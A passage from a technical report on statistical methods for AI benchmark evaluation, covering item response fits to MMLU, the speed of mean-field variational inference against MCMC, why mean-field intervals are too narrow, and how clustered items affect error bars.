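In September 2026, Paquin and Jain published a much larger fit in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*. It used the answers of 1,000 openly available AI models to all 14,042 questions in MMLU, about 14 million answers in total. They used NumPyro to fit a statistical model with an ability for each AI model and a difficulty and discrimination for each question. Their main analysis tested how well features of a question's text, such as the density of named entities, predicted its estimated difficulty.

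Paquin and Jain checked these difficulty estimates without relying on the approximate posterior. They split the AI models at random into two groups of 500, fitted each group separately, and found a correlation of 0.992 between the two sets of estimates. With so many answers per question, the estimates were precise enough for the main analysis.

The number of questions also overstates the evidence because MMLU's 14,042 questions come from 57 subjects, and questions in the same subject share topics, sources, authors and format. Paquin and Jain warn that the effective sample size is closer to 57 than to 14,042. For the effects of the text features, allowing for the subjects increased the standard errors by a median factor of 1.65, which is equivalent to having about 5,200 independent questions. But for comparisons between whole groups of subjects, 57 is the better guide. For example, the researchers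 tested whether text features predict difficulty better in science and mathematics than elsewhere. The difference was statistically significant when they shuffled individual questions between the groups (p < 0.0001), but not when they shuffled whole subjects (p = 0.08).

The width of the posterior does matter for some of the audit's other results, such as whether stronger AI models lose more from additional reasoning steps in a question. The estimated effect was −0.086 logits, with an interval from −0.093 to −0.079. Paquin and Jain advise readers to rely on the sign and size of the estimate rather than the interval, because mean-field posteriors understate spread.

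They were similarly careful with the correlation between ability in science and mathematics and ability in other subjects. The variational fit put it at 0.965. To measure the uncertainty, they compared scores on random halves of the test, which gave 0.977 with an interval from 0.974 to 0.980. But they also argue that the two abilities differ because the posterior puts no probability on a correlation above 0.99. That argument depends on the posterior's width, which they advise against trusting, so the split-half result is stronger evidence.

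Paquin and Jain abandoned one fit that estimated the difficulties and the effects of the text features together, with an extra effect for each subject. Its credible intervals were about ten times narrower than the corresponding standard errors from the main analysis, and two of nine effects changed sign when the optimiser ran for longer. They attribute the failure to a model whose parameters the data could not determine, so it can't be blamed on the mean-field approximation alone.

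### Measured against MCMC

The most detailed timings come from tests taken by people. In *Variational Item Response Theory*, Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020) compared their variational method with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the log density to make longer moves. Both methods fitted a model with two parameters per item. Their main variational method used one shared function for all test-takers, and a variant fitted a separate normal distribution for each person.

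| Data | People × items | HMC | Shared function | Separate normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.56 million × 100 | 217 hours | 13 minutes | not given |
| Simulated | 10,000 × 6,250 | 4.3 hours | 6 minutes | not given |
| Online grammar quiz | 669,498 × 95 | about 120 hours | about 50 minutes | 12 hours |
| PISA 2015 science test | 519,334 × 183 | about 120 hours | 5 to 7 hours | 35 hours |

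The shared function was almost 1,000 times faster than HMC on the largest simulated data set. The separate normals, which are closer to what py-irt and the MMLU audit use, were only about 10 times faster on the grammar quiz and 3.4 times faster on the PISA test. Much of the larger speedup therefore came from sharing one function among hundreds of thousands of people, which would save almost no time in a small evaluation with four AI models.

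The comparison also ran HMC for unusually few steps. Wu and colleagues kept 200 draws after 100 warm-up steps, which tune the sampler and are then discarded, and did not use parallel processing. In his study of early stopping, Pilditch fitted hierarchical models in the HiBayES style with four chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 retained draws. That is 40 times as many steps in total, or 10 times as long if the four chains run in parallel. At those settings, the variational method would have had a larger speed advantage.

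The shared-function method predicted held-out answers as well as HMC did, except when there were very few people. It also closely matched HMC on the average number of correct answers per person and per item. Neither comparison tests whether the interval for an individual ability has the right width.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the shared function but made its approximation treat abilities and item parameters as independent. Its estimates had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the true values, compared with consistently more than 0.9 for the original version, in which the approximation for ability depended on the item parameters. The separate normals also treated abilities and items as independent, as mean-field approximations do, yet they recovered the true values well, so the failure seems to come from combining independence with a shared function.

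Lalor and Rodriguez timed py-irt against mirt, a popular R package that by default calculates point estimates by maximum likelihood, so their timings do not show how much time variational inference saves over MCMC. Beyond 1,000 items, mirt did not reliably finish. On a graphics processor (GPU), py-irt took less than a minute for more than 100,000 items and 100 test-takers. Lalor and Rodriguez state that MCMC in Stan takes substantially longer, but they give no times for it.

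### How the cost grows

Both methods spend most of their time calculating the slope of the log joint density. Each calculation adds up one term per observation, so the total work is roughly:

- for HMC: chains × steps per chain × slope calculations per step × observations
- for variational inference: optimiser steps × draws per step × observations used per step

HMC normally uses every observation each time it calculates a gradient. Variational inference can use a random subset instead. Wu and colleagues used batches of 16 people, or 128 for the two largest data sets. The amount of computation in each optimiser step then doesn't depend on the number of people, though a larger data set may still need more steps.

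Computing time also depends on the number of unknowns, which grows with every new AI model and item. According to Wu and colleagues, the computation MCMC needs grows at least in proportion to that number. More unknowns can also mean that HMC has to take smaller moves, so each draw needs more slope calculations.

Mean-field keeps the computation for a variational fit small by using only two numbers per unknown. The main model in the MMLU audit has 29,084 unknowns: 1,000 abilities, 14,042 difficulties and 14,042 discriminations. A mean-field normal approximation needs 58,168 numbers, while a normal approximation with every correlation needs about 423 million, which is a strong practical reason to leave the correlations out at that size. The hierarchical model for 40 items has 54 unknowns, so the corresponding numbers are 108 and 1,539, and a laptop can easily handle either.

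### Is the saving worth having for a few dozen items?

Variational inference saves no time on the simplest evaluations, such as 20 unrelated items with a Beta posterior, because the posterior has an exact formula. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also gives formulas for graded scores, and recommends adding trials until the credible interval narrows to a chosen width. Each update takes almost no computing, so an evaluator can apply this stopping rule without MCMC or variational inference.

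A hierarchical model does require a fit, but a small one. Take 40 items with ten trials each. The number of correct trials on each item is enough for the calculation, so one slope calculation has only 40 data terms. Suppose HMC uses Pilditch's settings and needs 15 slope calculations per step. The four chains then process

4 × 3,000 × 15 × 40 = 7.2 million terms

This is about half the number needed for a single pass through the MMLU table. A variational fit with 10,000 steps and one draw per step processes 0.4 million terms, 18 times fewer. But a modern processor can handle either number quickly, and fixed overhead such as preparing the program to run can take longer than the arithmetic.

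Measured times for item response models are somewhat longer but still manageable. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) compared AI-written samplers with reference samplers on a range of standard models. The reference samplers took between 12.5 seconds and about 7 minutes on six item response models. A basic model with two parameters per item took 57 seconds, and a hierarchical version took 80.

The same comparison shows how much the choice of MCMC program matters. For the basic two-parameter model, the AI-written sampler took 7.7 seconds and the reference sampler took 57. For the worst-estimated unknown, both had an effective sample size of about 260, meaning their draws were worth about 260 independent ones. On a classic model of law school admission test results, however, the AI-written sampler was almost 14 times slower than the reference for the same effective sample size. An evaluator who finds MCMC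 too slow can therefore try a faster sampler before switching to an approximation. The HiBayES package fits its models with NumPyro, which compiles them for speed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Getting Started* describes an optional version for GPUs.

Wu and colleagues promote variational inference, but they recommend HMC when data are scarce because it is "fast enough and most accurate". Their shared-function method did poorly with only 100 simulated people, which they first attributed to the small sample. They later found that the optimiser had not run for long enough. Training for ten times as long raised the correlation between estimated and true abilities from 0.58 to 0.95, but reduced the time saved. For data sizes under 10,000, they later advised either HMC or their variational method.

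No published study appears to compare mean-field variational inference directly with MCMC on a small AI evaluation. The case for MCMC on evaluations this small therefore rests on run times for similar models and on the known errors of mean-field approximations.

Computing time is also a small part of the cost of such an evaluation, because forty agent tasks can cost thousands of dollars in tokens and the fit needs only a few minutes on an ordinary processor. The analyst's time matters more. Luettgau and colleagues rate quality control for hierarchical models as high-effort, because the analyst must check that the fit has converged and that its conclusions are valid. Variational inference does not remove this work, and if the analyst runs MCMC to check the variational intervals, it saves no computing time either.

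### Where speed still counts

Simulation studies need many fits, even when each one is small. The main coverage test by Bowyer and colleagues, for example, used 80,000 data sets. Fitting a hierarchical model to that many data sets on one machine would take about 56 days at one minute per fit and less than five days at five seconds per fit. Using many machines would shorten both times. The study should use the same fitting method as the final analysis, though, because an evaluator can't infer the coverage of MCMC intervals from that of mean-field intervals.

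Adaptive testing, which chooses each new item based on the answers so far, also requires repeated updates. If the item difficulties are already known, only the AI model's ability is unknown. Calculating the posterior at a few hundred possible abilities is then almost exact, so neither method is needed. Speed matters when the difficulties of new items must be estimated during the test. At one minute per fit, refitting after each of 40 items adds 40 minutes. That may be acceptable for agent tasks that run for hours, but not for multiple-choice questions that an AI model answers in seconds.

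Variational inference has the clearest advantage when an evaluator analyses a small evaluation together with a large leaderboard. For example, an evaluator might test a new AI model on 40 MMLU questions and use the answers of 1,000 earlier models to estimate how hard those questions are. A joint fit has to process all the models' answers, which can be very slow with MCMC.

The evaluator can also estimate the difficulties with a variational fit of the leaderboard, then estimate the new model's ability with a more exact method. For a question of medium difficulty and typical discrimination, 1,000 answers give a difficulty estimate with a standard error of about 0.06 logits, compared with about 0.32 for the ability of an AI model that answers 40 such questions. Treating the difficulties as known therefore adds little error, provided that their errors are mostly independent and that the questions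 are as hard for the new model as they were for the earlier ones. The second condition may not hold. Paquin and Jain estimated difficulties separately from 99 older AI models and 606 recent ones, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.83. Estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97.

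## Why does a mean-field posterior usually come out too narrow?

A mean-field fit leaves out the correlations between unknowns, which usually makes the variance of each unknown too small. When the posterior is normal, the mean-field variance of an unknown is exactly the variance that would remain if the evaluator already knew all the others. The interval is too short because the others are uncertain too.

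### The variance with everything else fixed

Suppose the posterior is normal with means z̄ and covariance matrix V, and let Λ be the precision matrix, the inverse of V. The mean-field approximation q gives unknown k a mean m_k and a standard deviation s_k. The KL divergence is then

KL(q‖p) = ½ (m − z̄)ᵀ Λ (m − z̄) + ½ Σ ( Λ_kk s_k² − ln s_k² ) + constant

The first term is zero when m equals z̄ and positive otherwise, so the fitted means are exact. In the sum, each s_k² appears on its own. Setting the slope with respect to s_k² to zero gives Λ_kk − 1/s_k² = 0, or

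s_k² = 1 / Λ_kk

To see what this quantity means, hold all the other unknowns at any fixed values. The log density is then a quadratic in z_k whose squared term has the coefficient −Λ_kk/2, so z_k is normal with variance 1/Λ_kk. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this fact to show why the reported variance can't be too large. By the law of total variance,

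variance of z_k = (variance left once the others are fixed) + (variance of the best prediction of z_k from the others)

Mean-field keeps the first part and drops the second. As a share of the total, the dropped part is R², the proportion of the variance in z_k that a linear regression on all the other unknowns would explain. Hence

s_k² / V_kk = 1 − R²

The reported variance is right only for an unknown that is uncorrelated with all the others. Textbooks usually prove this for two unknowns. In *One of my favorite papers (that I have written)*, Margossian (2025) recalls that he expected the general case to be a simple exercise, but it took him and a colleague much longer.

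The earlier example had two abilities, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. R² is 0.64, so mean-field keeps 36% of the variance and 60% of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval extends 1.18 logits either side of the mean instead of 1.96, and contains only 76% of the posterior probability. Weaker correlations do much less harm:

| Correlation | Variance kept | Standard deviation kept | Posterior probability inside the "95%" interval |
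|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% | 76% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 31% | 46% |

Negative correlations have the same effect, because R² depends on the square of the correlation.

Coverage over repeated data sets follows a similar pattern. In an example with three unknown means from *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019), the mean-field intervals covered the truth too rarely when the means were strongly dependent in the posterior, and coverage approached 95% as the dependence weakened. The paper also proves that when the approximation treats hidden variables as independent too, they add a term to the reported precision and so shorten the intervals further. This fits the formula above, since hidden variables are among the "others" that mean-field holds fixed.

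### Why the optimiser prefers narrow factors

An independent distribution with the correct variance of 1 for each ability has a divergence KL(q‖p) of 1.27, compared with 0.51 for the optimiser's variances of 0.36. The wider distribution gives the same density to a point where both abilities are a logit above their means as to a point where the first is a logit above and the second a logit below. Under the posterior, the density at the first point is about 85 times the density at the second. The probability that the wider distribution places around the second point therefore adds heavily to the divergence, and narrowing both factors removes much of that probability.

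*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) describes the shrinkage as a kind of averaging. In the example, the posterior has a variance of 1.8 in the direction where both abilities rise together and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The true variance of each ability is the ordinary average of these two variances, 1. The mean-field variance is their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/1.8 + 1/0.2) = 0.36, which is much closer to 0.2 than to 1.8.

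The approximation has a variance of 0.36 in every direction, so it is too narrow in the first direction (a fifth of the true variance) and too wide in the second (1.8 times the true variance). These two ratios average exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that the same is true of any normal posterior when the ratios are averaged over all its principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which it has no correlation. Some combinations of unknowns, such as the difference between these two abilities, therefore come out too uncertain.

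### Many correlated unknowns

Moderate correlations do more damage when there are many of them. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, work out the case of n unknowns in which every pair has the same correlation e. The correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal and e everywhere else, and inverting it gives

share of variance kept = (1 − e)(1 + (n − 1)e) / (1 + (n − 2)e)

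For n = 2 this reduces to 1 − e². For n = 10 and e = 0.5 it is 0.5 × 5.5 / 5 = 0.55, compared with 0.75 for two unknowns at the same correlation. The mean-field standard deviation is then 74% of the exact posterior's, and the mean-field 95% interval contains about 85% of the exact posterior probability.

As n grows, the share falls towards 1 − e. Equal correlations arise when each unknown is the sum of a shared part, which has a fraction e of the variance, and a part of its own. With many unknowns, the others determine the shared part almost exactly, so holding them fixed leaves only the variance of the unknown's own part. Most of the fall happens at small n. At e = 0.5, the share is 0.55 for ten unknowns and 0.51 for fifty. Clustered items produce such correlations because all the items in a cluster share its effect.

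In an item response model, the size of the error can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose four AI models each answer the same 40 items with an 80% chance of success throughout, and the prior on ability is Normal(0, 1.5). In a normal approximation to the posterior of the Rasch model, each answer adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the precision of an ability. With everything else fixed,

Λ_kk = 1/1.5² + 40 × 0.16 = 6.84

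Mean-field therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.38 logits. The true value comes from inverting the full precision matrix for all 44 unknowns. With a Normal(0, 1) prior on difficulty, the true standard deviation is 0.41, so the mean-field interval is only about 6% too short. With an almost flat prior, the true standard deviation is 0.82, so the mean-field interval is less than half the right length.

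The mean-field value is the same in both cases because the prior on difficulty doesn't enter the diagonal entry for ability. But a nearly flat prior no longer fixes the location of the scale, so the abilities and difficulties can all rise or fall together. The correlation between any two abilities increases from 0.13 to 0.78.

Mean-field can be accurate even with many unknowns. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) gives conditions under which mean-field should recover the variances as well as the means. The main condition is that the sum of the squared links between coefficients grows more slowly than the number of coefficients. A chain in which every unknown is linked to its neighbours with a fixed strength violates this condition, and its mean-field variances are too small.

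### Wrong variances, nearly the right volume

Variances describe one unknown at a time. Entropy, the average of −ln p, describes the spread of the whole joint distribution. For a normal distribution it is half the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, plus a constant. It therefore behaves like the logarithm of the volume that holds most of the probability. Margossian and Saul split the difference in entropy into two parts:

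entropy of posterior − entropy of q = ½ Σ ln( V_kk / s_k² ) − ½ ln( 1 / |C| )

|C| is the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when nothing is correlated and close to 0 when correlations are strong. The first term is the shrinkage, because smaller variances reduce the volume of q. The second is the delinkage, because removing correlations increases the volume. An independent distribution fills corners that a correlated one with the same variances leaves almost empty. Margossian and Saul call this the shrinkage-delinkage trade-off. They prove that the shrinkage term is always at least as large as the delinkage term, so q never has more entropy than a normal posterior. They also prove that the gap between the two terms equals the minimised KL divergence. For the two abilities, the gap is 1.02 − 0.51 = 0.51, which matches the divergence found above.

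The two terms can nearly cancel even when every variance is badly wrong. With an equal correlation of 0.8, the formulas give:

| Unknowns | Variance kept | Shrinkage term | Delinkage term | Entropy gap | Gap per unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 22% | 7.53 | 6.19 | 1.34 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 20% | 79.97 | 77.47 | 2.50 | 0.025 |

As the number of unknowns grows, the variance estimates get worse while the entropy gap per unknown shrinks towards zero. Margossian writes that when he first saw this in his experiments, he suspected a bug, because two-dimensional plots showed an approximation far smaller than the posterior. The plots were misleading because they showed only a two-dimensional projection of a 64-dimensional shape.

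With 100 unknowns, the posterior has a variance of 0.2 in 99 directions and 80.2 in the direction where all the unknowns rise together. Mean-field has a variance of about 0.202 in every direction, which is almost right for the 99 but far too small for the last. Each direction contributes equally to the logarithm of the volume, so this one error adds little to the gap per unknown. But that direction supplies 80% of each unknown's variance, so the intervals evaluators report for individual unknowns are much too narrow.

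A high evidence lower bound is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are right. In the last row of the table, the best mean-field bound is only 2.5 below log p(y), yet each interval is less than half the correct length. The cancellation also depends on the pattern of correlations. In one of Margossian and Saul's examples, where ten unknowns have random positions on a line and their correlations weaken with distance, the entropy gap is much larger than with equal correlations.

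### No factorised approximation gets everything right

A different fitting method could avoid the shrinkage, but it would still misstate other measures of uncertainty. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul prove that if any of the unknowns are correlated, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three measures: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal of Λ), and the generalised variance (the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread). Their impossibility theorem doesn't assume a normal posterior or any particular way of fitting q.

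For the two abilities, the three choices look like this:

| What q matches | Variance of each ability | Precision of each ability | Generalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Precisions | 0.36 | **2.78** | 0.13 |
| Overall spread | 0.60 | 1.67 | **0.36** |
| True posterior | 1 | 2.78 | 0.36 |

Part of the proof follows from the posterior's generalised variance, which is the product of its marginal variances and |C|, the determinant of its correlation matrix. |C| is below 1 whenever there is any correlation. The generalised variance of a factorised q is just the product of its marginal variances, so if those match the posterior's and the posterior has any correlation, q's generalised variance must be too large.

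Minimising KL(q‖p) matches the precisions. Other measures of divergence lead to other choices, and for normal posteriors Margossian and colleagues put them in a fixed order by the variances they produce. Chen, Nott and Tan (2025), in *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference*, extend part of that ordering to a wider class of divergences. Their formulas give these variances for each of the two abilities, where the true value is 1:

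| Divergence | Variance |
|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | 0.22 |
| Fisher, averaged over q | 0.28 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.36 |
| α-divergence with α = ½ | 0.60 |
| KL(p‖q) | 1.00 |
| Score-based, averaged over the posterior | 1.64 |

Score-based and Fisher divergences compare the slopes of the two log densities instead of their values, so they don't require the unknown constant p(y). The score-based version also has fast update formulas. However, under mean-field the versions that average over q shrink the variances even more than KL(q‖p) does. With three or more strongly correlated unknowns, the score-based version can reduce a variance to zero, which Margossian and colleagues call variational collapse.

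The α-divergences lie between the two KL divergences. For a normal posterior, there is always a value of α between 0 and 1 that gives the correct entropy, but that value depends on the correlations and the number of unknowns, so an analyst can't choose it in advance. Gradient estimates for these divergences are also very noisy. Even with 10,000 draws per step, Margossian and colleagues minimized them only on their smallest problems.

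Minimising KL(p‖q) gives the variances an evaluator wants, but it requires averages over the posterior. Margossian and colleagues minimised it in their experiments by running MCMC for a long time and copying the means and variances of the draws. An evaluator with those draws could read the intervals from them and would not need the approximation.

### Tests on posteriors that are not normal

The posterior of a hierarchical evaluation model is not exactly normal, so the formulas above are only a guide. Margossian and Saul tested how well they hold on five Bayesian models with 3 to 305 unknowns, including a binomial regression and a disease map of Finland. For each model, they fitted ADVI with independent normal factors and compared its variances with those from 16,000 MCMC draws.

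In all five models the mean-field variances were too small on average, and the average shrinkage was close to what the formula 1/Λ_kk predicts for a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. Individual variances were less predictable, and in one model some were larger than the true values. For a sixth target, a mixture of two well-separated normal distributions, the variances were far smaller than the formula predicts, because the approximation covered only one of the two and missed the distance between them.

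Two of the five models are versions of the eight-schools problem, a standard example that estimates the effect of a test-preparation programme in each of eight schools. The problem has the same structure as an evaluation with eight domains and partial pooling. The first version, in which some variances came out too large, has ten unknowns: the common mean, the spread between schools, and each school's standardised departure from the mean. The second has nine because it fixes the spread at a small value. This keeps all eight effects close to the common mean, and since the data leave that mean uncertain, the effects rise and fall with it.

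Margossian and Saul report the following measure for each version:

(1/n) ln( |V| / product of the mean-field variances )

The measure is 0.011 for the first version and 0.339 for the second. Taking exponentials gives a generalised variance for the posterior that is larger than the approximation's by about 1% per unknown in the first version and 40% in the second. Half of the measure is an upper limit on the entropy gap per unknown, because a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance matrix.

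These numbers understate the error in the variances because they measure overall spread, which includes the delinkage term. In a normal posterior with nine equally correlated unknowns, a value of 0.339 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.87, and mean-field would keep only about 15% of each variance. With ten unknowns, a value of 0.011 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.07, and mean-field would keep about 97%. The real eight-schools posteriors don't have equal correlations, so these figures show only roughly how much the two versions differ.

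The ordering of divergences is less reliable for hierarchical models. Margossian and colleagues checked it on six targets, using MCMC to estimate the true variances where they had no formula. The variances followed the predicted order for a logistic regression with 25 unknowns, but not for the eight schools model, a larger hierarchical model of radon levels in houses, or a model of changing volatility. The entropies of the approximations followed the predicted order on all six targets. A divergence that gives larger variances in theory may therefore not do so for every unknown in an evaluation model.

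### When the means are still right

The fitted means are less sensitive to departures from normality than the fitted variances are. Margossian and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* that the fitted mean is exact when the posterior is symmetric about a point and log-concave, even if q ignores the posterior's correlations. In one of their examples, independent normal factors exactly recover the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution whose two unknowns have a correlation of 0.9.

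The posterior is most likely to be symmetric when there are very few observations or very many. The same paper fits a logistic regression with three coefficients to different numbers of observations. With no data the posterior is the symmetric prior, and with 128 observations it is nearly symmetric, so the mean-field and MCMC estimates of the mean agree. With four observations the posterior is skewed, and the mean-field estimate is less accurate.

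Hierarchical models have another source of asymmetry, because the standard deviation between groups usually has a skewed posterior. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (Margossian, Rankin and Saul, 2025) shows that variational inference can still get the means of some unknowns exactly right when others are skewed. In the paper's example, the group effects are centred on the same point whatever the standard deviation is. Once there are data, partial pooling usually breaks this condition, because each domain's estimate depends on the standard deviation between domains. The guarantee then no longer applies directly, and the mean-field estimate for a domain may be slightly off as well as too certain.

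## What happens when results on related items are correlated?

An AI model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Either of two independence assumptions can then make the interval for its accuracy too short. First, the statistical model may treat the items as unrelated, which makes even an exact posterior too narrow. Adding a cluster effect for each passage corrects this. Second, the mean-field approximation treats the unknowns as independent in the posterior, however good the statistical model is. The cluster effects are correlated with the overall mean in the posterior, and mean-field discards that correlation, so the mean-field interval can be shorter with cluster effects than without them.

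This matters mainly for generalised accuracy, because benchmark accuracy doesn't depend on how typical the passages are. Below, the overall mean is the expected accuracy over new passages and new questions.

### How strongly benchmark items cluster

The usual measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Suppose a test has J clusters of K questions each, so n = JK. Let σ_b² be the variance between clusters and σ_w² the variance within them. The average score then has the error variance

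σ_b²/J + σ_w²/n = (total variance / n) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. It is 1 when results in a cluster are uncorrelated and K when they are identical, since each cluster then gives only as much information as one question.

An evaluator can also allow for clusters without a hierarchical model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. It starts with the ordinary error variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

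(1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores and s̄ is the overall average. The sum is positive when questions in a cluster tend to be above or below average together. Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. RACE-H and DROP ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column below gives the intraclass correlation implied by the ratio of standard errors. This estimate is based on the assumption that clusters are equal in size, and it tends to be too high when sizes vary.

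| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors from a table of item results. The paper attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's figure comes from DROP questions that share a passage. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, and the same formula applies to them.

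Clusters can also be much larger than a passage, such as a whole subject in MMLU, which has 57. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU and randomly split each subject's questions in half. Within each of four broad domains, the subject scores from the two halves had correlations of 0.66 to 0.95, so most of the differences between subjects were not due to chance.

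Lin and colleagues then calculated 95% intervals for the average subject score. The intervals were ±0.7 to 0.8 percentage points when the calculation treated questions as independent, and ±3.3 to 5.3 points when it allowed for variation between subjects. The wider intervals use a deliberately conservative bound, but a simple normal calculation from the spread of the 57 subject scores still gives ±2.5 to 4.4 points, at least three times the width obtained by assuming independence for every model.

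### Clusters that nobody labelled

Many test sets contain groups of similar prompts that, unlike passages and subjects, nobody has labelled. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for such groups in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the Hopkins statistic. The statistic compares the distance from random points to the nearest prompt with the distance from prompts to their nearest neighbours. A value near 0.5 means the prompts are spread at random, and one near 1 means they are strongly clustered. The values ranged from 0.61 for copyright prompts in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.90 for world history questions in MMLU.

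These values are weak evidence about an evaluation's results, because they depend only on the wording of the prompts. Embeddings also rarely fill their space evenly, so a value slightly above 0.5 may not indicate distinct groups.

In a second experiment, Llewellyn and colleagues used actual results from two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. They ran each model 25 times on each of four sets of 36 to 64 adversarial prompts from Garak, a tool that scans AI models for vulnerabilities. They then fitted a Bayesian model that groups prompts with similar embeddings, gives each group a single success probability and treats the number of groups as unknown. Its average error in predicting held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of statistical models without groups, so similar prompts did tend to have similar success rates.

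There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as groups, and Llewellyn and colleagues interpret this ratio as the factor by which standard methods overcount independent samples. That interpretation may overstate the problem, because prompts in a group probably differ at least slightly in success probability, and any differences would carry extra information.

The correction sometimes narrowed the interval. For Mamba on prompts designed to elicit terminal control codes, the conventional interval was 22% to 40% and the corrected one was 24% to 28%. The corrected interval describes average success over the groups in the test set, which the 25 repeats measure precisely. An interval for new groups of prompts would also need to include the variation between groups.

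### Ten passages with five questions each

A small example shows how both independence assumptions affect the interval. Suppose an AI model answers five questions on each of ten passages and gets half of the 50 questions right. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.25. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, close to the value for MGSM, σ_b² is 0.075 and σ_w² is 0.175. The example treats the scores as normally distributed, the two variances as known and the prior on the overall mean as flat, so that the algebra is exact.

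The error variance of the overall mean has two parts:

- 0.075/10 = 0.0075, because these ten passages may be easier or harder than passages in general
- 0.175/50 = 0.0035, because the AI model's results also vary between questions on the same passage

They add up to 0.011, so the standard error is 10.5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 29% to 71%. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 50 questions provide about as much information as 23 independent ones.

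An evaluator who leaves out the cluster effects gets a variance of 0.25/50 = 0.005 and a standard error of 7.1 points. The nominal 95% interval is 36% to 64%, but intervals computed this way contain the true mean only 81% of the time. MCMC and mean-field both give this interval because the overall mean is the only unknown, so there are no posterior correlations for mean-field to ignore.

Now add a cluster effect cⱼ for each passage, written as its deviation from the overall mean μ. Question i on passage j has the score

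yᵢⱼ = μ + cⱼ + (question-level variation)

The hierarchical model at the start of the report uses this form. MCMC now gives the correct standard error of 10.5 points, but correcting the statistical model has made the mean-field interval worse. Mean-field gives a standard error of 5.9 points, and its interval of 38% to 62% has 73% coverage.

| Statistical model | MCMC | Coverage | Mean-field | Coverage |
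|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cluster effects | 7.1 points | 81% | 7.1 points | 81% |
| Clusters as deviations from the mean | 10.5 points | 95% | 5.9 points | 73% |
| Clusters as levels | 10.5 points | 95% | 8.7 points | 89% |

The last row uses the same statistical model but describes each passage by its accuracy level aⱼ = μ + cⱼ instead of its deviation cⱼ. This doesn't change the exact posterior for μ, but it changes the mean-field interval considerably.

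### Why each form keeps only part of the variance

Statisticians use "centred" for the version with levels, because the prior for each aⱼ is centred on μ, and "non-centred" for the version with deviations. *A General Framework for the Parametrization of Hierarchical Models* (Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Sköld, 2007) defines a non-centred form as one in which the cluster unknowns are independent of the overall parameters in the prior.

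Holding all the other unknowns fixed, as mean-field does, leaves a variance that depends only on how μ² enters the log joint density. For the non-centred form,

log p(μ, c, y) = −Σᵢⱼ (yᵢⱼ − μ − cⱼ)² / (2σ_w²) − Σⱼ cⱼ² / (2σ_b²) + constant

Only the first sum contains μ. It has n terms, so the coefficient of μ² is −n/(2σ_w²) and the mean-field variance is

σ_w² / n = 0.175/50 = 0.0035

For the centred form,

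log p(μ, a, y) = −Σᵢⱼ (yᵢⱼ − aⱼ)² / (2σ_w²) − Σⱼ (aⱼ − μ)² / (2σ_b²) + constant

Now only the second sum contains μ. It has J terms, so the mean-field variance is

σ_b² / J = 0.075/10 = 0.0075

The true variance is the sum of these two expressions, so each form keeps exactly the part that the other one loses.

This happens because mean-field calculates the variance of μ as if the evaluator already knew every deviation cⱼ or every level aⱼ, depending on which the statistical model uses. If the evaluator knew the deviations, they would know how much easier or harder than usual the ten passages are, and the only uncertainty left would come from variation between questions. If they knew the levels, they would know the AI model's exact accuracy on each passage, but not how typical the passages are.

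The individual correlations behind the loss are modest. In the non-centred form, each cⱼ has a posterior correlation of −0.42 with μ. The data mostly determine their sum, so a higher mean implies lower deviations. But all ten deviations tend to fall together as the mean rises, and jointly they explain 68% of its variance. In the centred form, the levels explain the other 32%.

### Choosing between the two forms

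Dividing each part by the total gives the share of the true variance that mean-field keeps:

- non-centred: (1 − ρ) / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]
- centred: Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

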